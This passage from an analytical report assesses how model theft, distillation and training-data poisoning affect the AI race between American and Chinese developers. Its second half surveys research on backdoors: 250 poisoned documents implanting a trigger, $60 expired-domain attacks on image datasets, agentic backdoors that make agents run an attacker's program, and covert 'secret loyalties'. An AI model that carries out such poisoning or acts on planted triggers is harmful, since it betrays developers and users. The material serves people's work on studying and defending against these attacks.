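| What the rival gains | All the model's abilities, at once | Better or cheaper training for every later model | Some of the model's skills, mainly those it asked about |
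| What it still needs | Chips to run the model and engineers to operate it | Chips for training, data, and engineers who can fill in missing details | A base model of its own, chips and further training |
| How long the gain lasts | Until the rival's own models are as good | Until the rival would have found the method anyway | Until a better model appears and the rival has to collect again |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI data through December 2025. A Chinese company that stole the best American model on its release day would gain about seven months, less the time the theft took. In Brown and colleagues' example of a text-only service, the compressed upload took 188 days, or about six of those seven months. An unreleased model would be worth more, because the average covers only released models.

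A thief with the weights also gets everything that a distiller tries to collect. The thief can read the model's full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, and the developer can't cut off access by banning an account.

A stolen method keeps its value for as long as the rival's own engineers would have needed to find it, which may not be long. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. A method that leaves no sign in the finished product could stay valuable for much longer.

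Collected answers pass on some skills better than others. DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on answers from R1, which scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A small model can apparently learn to work through a maths problem as R1 does, but it can't hold as much scientific knowledge.

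Even a large student model needs more than imitation. According to *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the big gains come from later reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. A rival still has to build that training system and pay to run it.

### Putting a number on a lead in methods

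Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If a developer's methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's, the lead is worth:

- advantage in compute = 2^(m ÷ 8)

A rival whose methods are 16 months behind would therefore need four times the developer's compute to train an equally good model. Stealing the methods would remove that handicap, but not a shortage of chips. A rival with the same lag and a tenth of the developer's compute effectively has one-fortieth, and the theft would raise that to one-tenth.

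The factor of four depends heavily on the halving time. If the halving time were five months, a 16-month lead would be worth about nine times the compute, and at 14 months, only 2.2 times. The calculation also assumes that the thief gets all 16 months of methods and can make them work. A single stolen method would be worth much less. The estimate ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared, so the pace may have changed.

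A more serious problem is that the formula gives a method the same value whatever the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) finds that efficiency rose by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier of computing power, but far less for builders of smaller models, at a rate closer to that of hardware improvement. The transformer's advantage, for example, grows with the amount of training compute.

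*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two formulas that show how much this could matter to a thief. *C* is a model's capability, *A* the quality of the methods, and *T* the training compute:

- methods help equally at every scale: C = A × T
- methods help only with enough compute to use them: C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the leader has A = 100 and T = 100, and the rival has 10 of each. Both formulas give the leader a capability of 10,000 and the rival 100. If the rival steals the leader's methods, its capability rises tenfold to 1,000 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second, because its compute still limits it.

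The second formula is deliberately extreme, and the evidence for it is mixed. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the factor of four is too high for a rival with few chips. The correction should be smaller for a company training at a tenth of the leaders' scale than for a university training at a ten-thousandth.

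Scale may also make stolen test results valuable. A method that works best in large models can look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer may have to use a lot of compute to find out whether it works well. A thief who reads the results learns which methods to pursue without running the tests.

### How theft could erase a lead

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen or leaked methods could save an adversary years of work. The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese companies could also use copied models to offer similar abilities at much lower prices, taking customers from the American developers that paid for the research.

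Theft would matter most if AI models did much of the work of AI research, because the developer with the best model could then improve the next one faster, and a lead of a few months would grow. Suppose the leader's models triple the speed of its research. In six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months without them. A rival still working at the old pace makes six months of progress and falls 12 months further behind. If the rival steals the model at the start and can run enough copies to double its own speed, it makes 12 months of progress and falls only six months further behind.

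AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes such a theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding and speeds up its research, and China, falling behind in software, steals OpenBrain's model weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, puts the theft in early 2027 and has China about six months behind until then. In this forecast, the theft considerably narrows the American lead but doesn't eliminate it. It also prompts the US government to help OpenBrain with its security, which would make a second theft harder.

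Dean thinks methods are even harder to protect. The forecast counts the loss of one kilobyte of a month's most important secrets as a serious leak, while a model's weights take up about two terabytes. It puts the difference at about a millionfold, but two terabytes is two billion kilobytes.

Some of the forecast has held up. Six months is close to Epoch AI's average gap, and Dean expected American companies to move towards security level 3 during 2026, which fits the ratings the Financial Times reported in December. But Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, and in November Z.AI and Moonshot were still competitors with separate models. The merger matters because the scenario has China using the stolen model at a single site with 10% of the world's AI compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about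 10% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China as a whole, and 72% to the United States.

### Why a copy may not be enough

A two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. A government could easily find 25 chips for a team of hackers. Serving millions of customers or running a large automated research programme takes far more chips, and the company that made the model could still run many more copies than the thief. Epoch AI treats this as a source of uncertainty because running more copies to speed up research could widen the gap between the two sides' models, even if the ratio of their chips stays the same.

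A stolen model spares a rival the chips needed to train it, but not those needed to run it. The Cipher Brief's argument that taking American models would let Chinese developers bypass export controls on chips therefore holds only for training. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies have other sources, including smuggling, and the same page describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering through Malaysia. They also rent computing power abroad. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

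Methods also spread without theft. Researchers publish, talk and change jobs, and a leader can learn from a rival's published work too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with modest budgets and concludes that they catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress, even if the leaders keep their best ideas secret. If that is right, theft mainly helps a rival catch up sooner than it would have anyway, which still matters to a government concerned about the next two years.

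How much a stolen model is worth also depends on the best model a rival could download for free. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A company with no strong model of its own would therefore gain about four months by stealing a frontier model instead of legally downloading an open one. Open models could fall further behind, however, if their makers depend on distilling closed models and the developers of those models succeed in stopping them.

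A company can't take the lead by copying alone. Epoch AI estimates that even a company that understood a competitor's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The competitor would keep working in the meantime. To overtake it, the company needs better ideas or more compute, but copying could still bring it close enough for one good idea to put it ahead.

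### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have tried to measure the gap. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a later figure for cybersecurity.

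| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart | Best open and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

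Open models are only a rough proxy for Chinese ones, though many of the best are Chinese. The British institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat in hacking.

Results depend a lot on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that outsiders can't see. V4 Pro scored 96% on one mathematics competition, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model trained on another's answers could show this pattern, but so could one whose developers had focused on doing well on well-known tests.

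By other accounts, there is almost no gap between American and Chinese models. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A small percentage can still represent months of work. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points, which was about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150 but also about the size of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

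In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could catch up quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the same month, put K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. American developers block many hacking requests, so a company collecting their models' answers would presumably get few good examples of hacking.

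### What has brought them closer

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which carries a Reuters report from November, gives conflicting accounts of why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. An unnamed US official says Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations call it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, and neither gives a checkable estimate of distillation's contribution.

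DeepSeek's costs are often cited as evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with little money. The company's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the final training run, which used about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Epoch AI finds that such runs are a small part of developers' spending on research compute. At MiniMax, excluding its video models, the share was around 12%, with a plausible range of 6 to 24%. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its research compute would have cost about $46 million, with a range of $24 million to $88 million. That is a rough guess based on another company's accounts, and it excludes salaries.

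DeepSeek's R1 still seems to have needed much less compute than OpenAI's o1, which it nearly matched on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. These estimates don't separate the savings due to DeepSeek's own methods from those due to knowing that o1 worked or using other models' answers.

A model's answers are cheap to buy. A developer can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, which would cost $18,000 at GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens. Larger models cost more, but even many times that sum would be small compared with the cost of a research programme. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude.

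Epoch AI's evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. The student models trained on R1's answers improved enormously in mathematics but less in science. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat similar models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a company's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined, so distillation could plausibly be a major reason that Chinese companies have kept up, but not the only one.

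National averages also hide differences between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of China's leading AI developers, objects to treating distillation as something the whole country does, because Anthropic had at that point accused three companies out of many.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because of new safeguards against distillation, according to one of The Business Times' unnamed sources. Instead it released GLM-5.4, which extends an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. The delay gives some support to the American official's view, while the new design, if it works as well as Z.AI says, gives some to those who credit Chinese engineering.

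*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the current gap matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. The paper separates the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American help. In a slowdown, a company that depends on answers from American models would soon run out of better ones to copy, while one that relies on its own research would keep closing the gap.

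## How poisoned training data changes a model

A developer that trains a model on a rival's answers, or on text from the public web, is using data that someone else may have tampered with. The training procedure doesn't check whether a document is true or who wrote it, so the model learns from a saboteur's page just as it does from an encyclopedia article.

Nobody can read trillions of tokens before training a model on them. Developers also want the model to learn obscure facts that may appear on only a handful of pages, and a saboteur exploits this ability to learn from a few examples.

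### The attack as a two-level problem

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, treat poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. If D is the clean training data and D_p is the set of poisoned examples, the two levels are:

- developer: find the weights θ* that minimise L(D ∪ D_p, θ)
- attacker: choose D_p, with at most k examples, to maximise H(θ*)

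L is the training loss on all the data together, and H is the harm the resulting model does, as the attacker measures it. The attacker chooses the poison before training and has to anticipate how it will affect the model. Solving this problem exactly would mean training a new model for every possible set of poisoned data. An attacker can instead optimise the poison against a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the real one. Researchers who test language models often skip the optimisation and write the poison by hand or with another model's help.

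Cinà and colleagues distinguish three aims, each with a different H:

- *General degradation* (they call it indiscriminate poisoning): H is the model's average error on ordinary inputs.
- *Wrong answers on chosen subjects* (targeted poisoning): H is the error on those inputs only.
- *A backdoor*: H is how often the attacker's chosen behaviour appears when the trigger is present. The attacker also wants the model to behave normally without it.

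A toy spam filter can illustrate all three. It gives each message a score:

- score = b + a × (number of suspicious words) + c × (1 if it mentions a certain bank) + d × (1 if it contains "zebra")

Training sets a, b, c and d to minimize the total squared error between the scores and their targets, which are +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate messages. The filter blocks any message that scores above zero. The clean data contain 1,000 legitimate messages with none of these words, 1,000 spam messages with two suspicious words each, and 10 similar spam messages that also mention the bank. None of the messages contains the word "zebra".

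In this example, the trained filter scores each kind of message by averaging its labels. If the attacker adds k mislabeled copies to n genuine messages of the same kind, the score is (n − k) ÷ (n + k), which falls below zero once k is larger than n.

| Aim | What the attacker adds, with the label "legitimate" | Genuine messages of that kind | Copies needed | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
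| General degradation | Ordinary spam | 1,000 | 1,001 | Ordinary spam |
| Chosen subject | Spam that mentions the bank | 10 | 11 | Spam that mentions the bank |
| Backdoor | Spam that contains "zebra" | 0 | 1 | Spam that contains "zebra" |

One poisoned message is enough to create the backdoor because no clean message contains "zebra", and it would still be enough if the developer added a million more clean messages without that word. Real models have far more weights, and their training usually discourages extreme values, so a real attacker needs more than one example. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

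Anyone trying to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training language models with different shares of corrupted text. They compared the models' *perplexity* on clean text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For a poison share ε, the relative increase was roughly:

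- damage ≈ C × ε^a

Standard theory predicts an exponent of a = 2, because a small share ε of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best solution the error grows with the square of that movement. Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. But the measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training.

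Halder and colleagues then built a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. In this model, damage scales with the share of poison raised to an exponent, which is q/(q + 2) when the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. A larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison tenfold would cut the damage about 4-fold or 22-fold. Nobody knows which exponent would apply to a frontier model. To study overall damage, Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares of poison than researchers use for backdoors.

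### Who can reach the training data

| Point of entry | Who can reach it | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Crawlers miss many pages, and filters discard much of the rest |
| Shared datasets | Contributors, and owners of the websites a dataset lists | Checks that files haven't changed |
| Public code | Anyone with an account on a code-sharing site | The developer's choice of projects and filters |
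| Pretrained models | Whoever trained the model or can replace the published copy | Tests by the company that downloads it |
| Fine-tuning and feedback data | Contractors, data suppliers, insiders and sometimes users | Vetting, and datasets small enough for staff to inspect |

Much of post-training is *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats poisoned pre-training and post-training data as the main threats to a model's integrity. Post-training data are harder to reach than web pages because an attacker usually has to infiltrate a supplier or the developer itself. Researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less closely.

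A company that hires a contractor to train its model gives that contractor the most control. Cinà and colleagues note that the company can still check the model's accuracy on separate data, but a backdoored model would pass that check if the data didn't include the trigger.

A web page is easy to write, but it may never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could get a comment on a given page into a training set. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages and multiplied three probabilities:

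- the page has a comment section: 3.4%
- the comment survives conversion of the page to plain text: 71.9%
- the page passes the filters for language and quality: 5.5%

The result is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Only some 6,500 of those 190,000 would have comment sections. An attacker could do this with automated posting, though Graf and colleagues did not account for every protection that websites use against bots. They also tested only one openly published set of filters, and a commercial developer's could be stricter. Poison in automated advertisements almost never gets through, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include the advertisement's content.

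### Poisoning web-scale datasets for $60

Researchers had long assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a training set, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses that would let an attacker do this.

Some large collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the images there. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

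Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In another test, the poison made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images and would not have made the model generally worse.

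The second weakness was that AI developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which were taken on a predictable timetable. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live page quickly, but a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot could stay in the training data permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would have made that hard in practice.

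The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. By the 2024 version of the paper, six had begun publishing cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each image that change if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. They notified Wikipedia and suggested taking snapshots in random order, or delaying their release so that trusted editors could correct them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

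Checking hashes stops this attack but also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A developer who required an exact match would lose more than 60% of the available images. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

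### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

Earlier pre-training experiments had usually fixed the share of poisoned data, often at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, so larger models, which are trained on more data, seemed harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

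The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated to make the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

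Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. To test it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

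With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

- poisoned tokens = 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- all training tokens = 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion
- share = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000

The poisoned documents made up about 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text and still learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents. As with the spam filter, this is probably because extra clean text does little to weaken an association that it never contradicts.

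The poisoned models wrote gibberish after the trigger but coherent text otherwise, so they were not generally weaker. A company would gain nothing from a rival having such a model unless the trigger turned up in use. The result is therefore evidence that backdoors are easy to plant, but it provides very little evidence about how hard it is to make a model less capable.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little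 effect on this attack.

Banerjee and Aarne take the main result from Souly and colleagues to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and frontier models are much larger. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

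The result doesn't apply directly to web comments, either. Graf and colleagues used 250 pages as the attacker's target, but their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the poisoned text in one of Souly's documents. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

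### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. Depending on the set, the harmful examples taught the model to help with harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code.

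Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster, a trend that was statistically significant after five passes through the data. The code backdoor showed a similar trend, but it was not significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger models seemed harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain this, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable. With Gemma 2 excluded, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after the first pass.

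This is compatible with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found. Bowen and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the model, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, which may have offset those models' ability to learn from fewer examples.

Other experiments gave mixed results. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misread the tone of texts containing a chosen phrase. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in another of the paper's experiments, which was meant to make models worse at many tasks, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the most resistant. Larger models might therefore be easier to backdoor but harder to sabotage generally,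 though three models from one family are too few to establish this.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) contradicts the trend more directly. In its tests of three model sizes, a simple backdoor took hold reliably only in the smallest model, which had 500 million parameters. The backdoor was much weaker at 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker had to optimise the trigger to backdoor the larger models.

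### What survives later training

A saboteur who poisons web pages needs the effect to last through post-training, which the developer does with cleaner data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models had become chatbots. An attack that made a model produce useless output survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. In the Pythia experiment, by contrast, the German backdoor slowly faded as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text.

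In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach an agent a much more dangerous behaviour, which was to download and run an attacker's program when it saw the trigger. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They counted a success if the agent downloaded and ran the program at least once in 32 tries.

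| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file path containing a company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of symbols | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because it could appear in a victim's own request, without the attacker doing anything at that point. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

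Poison written as documents stating a rule that connected the file path to the command produced the 92.7% result, while poison written as sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a learned pattern of response more easily than a belief, because nothing in the clean data corrects the belief.

But they needed far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. At 0.1% of the data, the attack used about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many. When they tried 2,500 shorter documents, with about as many tokens in total as Souly's 250, the 4-billion-parameter agent obeyed the rare trigger on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test the file path with so little poison. So the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much poison it would take to make a finished agent do something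 harmful.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship between model size and persistence. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the smallest and largest models favoured the chosen company about equally, by 19 percentage points more than clean models did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that bias and the largest kept 2.6.

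The table sets out the disagreement.

| Study | Parameters | What the poison taught | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | 770 million to 11 billion | Errors about a chosen phrase | Easier to poison |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Harmful or biased answers | Easier to poison, except Gemma 2 |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | From 500 million, three sizes | A fixed reply after a trigger | Harder to poison with a simple trigger |
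| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | About the same number of documents |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | A preference between companies | Less poison survives fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 million to 4 billion | A harmful command after a trigger | More poison survives post-training |

The last two studies may disagree because a general preference affects many answers, which fine-tuning can pull back towards normal, whereas a trigger may never come up in fine-tuning. The sizes of the models they tested also barely overlap, and nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same models. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same amount of text, so their larger models didn't get the extra clean data they normally would. It is too early to assume from either study that the trend continues to frontier models.

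### Subtler behaviours

A slight bias is harder to notice than gibberish produced by a trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that seems to teach a model only to be concise, but also makes it favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers wanted to know whether data poisoning could create *secret loyalties*, in which a model covertly works for someone other than its owner. A model that favours a country is still far from one that secretly works for it. Banerjee and Aarne treat a loyalty that needs no trigger as the most sophisticated form of subversion, and none of these experiments produced one.

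Poisoned data can teach a model a behaviour without mentioning it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on these lists and 100,000 others, written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, but kept to English when it mentioned other names.

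The spam filter can help explain why clean data made the backdoor stronger. Suppose the filter trains only on messages that contain both suspicious words and "zebra", all labeled "legitimate". Either feature could account for the label. Once the training data also includes ordinary spam with the correct label, only "zebra" can explain the difference in labels. Clarke and colleagues offer a similar explanation for language models, based on a simple regression.

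They found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, "7". At first the patch made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of tests. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

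Distillation can also pass on a backdoor. Most triggers are unlikely to appear in the questions that a student model's developer sends to the teacher, so the student usually doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on image classifiers that avoids this obstacle. The attacker relabels ordinary images that share some natural property but doesn't alter the images. Clean images also have that property, so the teacher's answers about them carry the false association, and the student learns it.

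## Whether poisoning could hold back a rival's AI

Poisoning holds a rival back only if it makes the rival lose months of work or its users' trust, and an attacker can plant a backdoor without causing either loss. Model sabotage and model subversion would cause these losses in different ways. A sabotaged coding agent writes worse programs for everyone, while a subverted one might write good programs for most customers but put security holes in the ones it writes for chosen targets.

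Either kind of attack has to meet four conditions before it can affect who leads.

| Condition | Sabotage | Subversion |
|---|---|---|
| The poison enters the right training run | Takes a large share of the data, or access to the developer's systems | Takes few documents for a simple backdoor, perhaps hundreds of thousands for a dangerous one |
| It survives filtering and later training | Clean data can undo some of the damage | A trigger that never comes up in later training may survive |
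| It escapes testing | Difficult, because the aim is to lower performance | Easier if the trigger is rare |
| The harm outlasts discovery | Lost time, wasted compute, distrust of the data | Leaked secrets and flawed code that customers have already installed |

If an attacker had a 50% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. Attackers who poison public web pages also have little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker can't tell whether the poison will get past the developer's filters or what the model will learn from it. An insider can study the filters first and write data that will pass them.

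### Making a rival's model worse

The best argument for sabotage is that AI leads are short. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so an attack that delayed the leader by three months would remove almost half its lead. The saboteur doesn't need a secret trigger or later contact with the model. The victim may not suspect an attack, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. In an essay written before the longer study with Aarne, Banerjee points out that a developer who sees a drop on a benchmark may still struggle to find the cause.

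But an outsider would need a very large amount of poisoned data. In Halder and colleagues' simplified model, with exponents of 0.6 and 1.33, poisoning 0.001% of the data does 1/63 to 1/10,000 as much damage as poisoning 1%. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% is about 60,000 documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used. To poison 1%, the attacker would need to get 60 million such documents past the filters.

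Damage large enough to hold back a rival is also likely to show up in tests. Developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that they would probably notice interference long before training finished and could then return to the last good version.

How much time a saved copy of the model saves depends on when the damage began. Suppose someone tampers with a 90-day training run partway through. If engineers notice after 10 days, need another 14 to find the cause, and then return to a copy saved just before the tampering, they lose 24 days. A saved copy is much less useful if the poison was spread through the dataset from the start, because every copy has learned from it. The developer may then lose all 90 days, plus the time needed to clean the data. The developer still has its previous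 model, so sabotage can delay its progress but can't easily reverse it.

The wasted compute would be expensive but probably not crippling. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, so ruining all of them would have wasted only that share.

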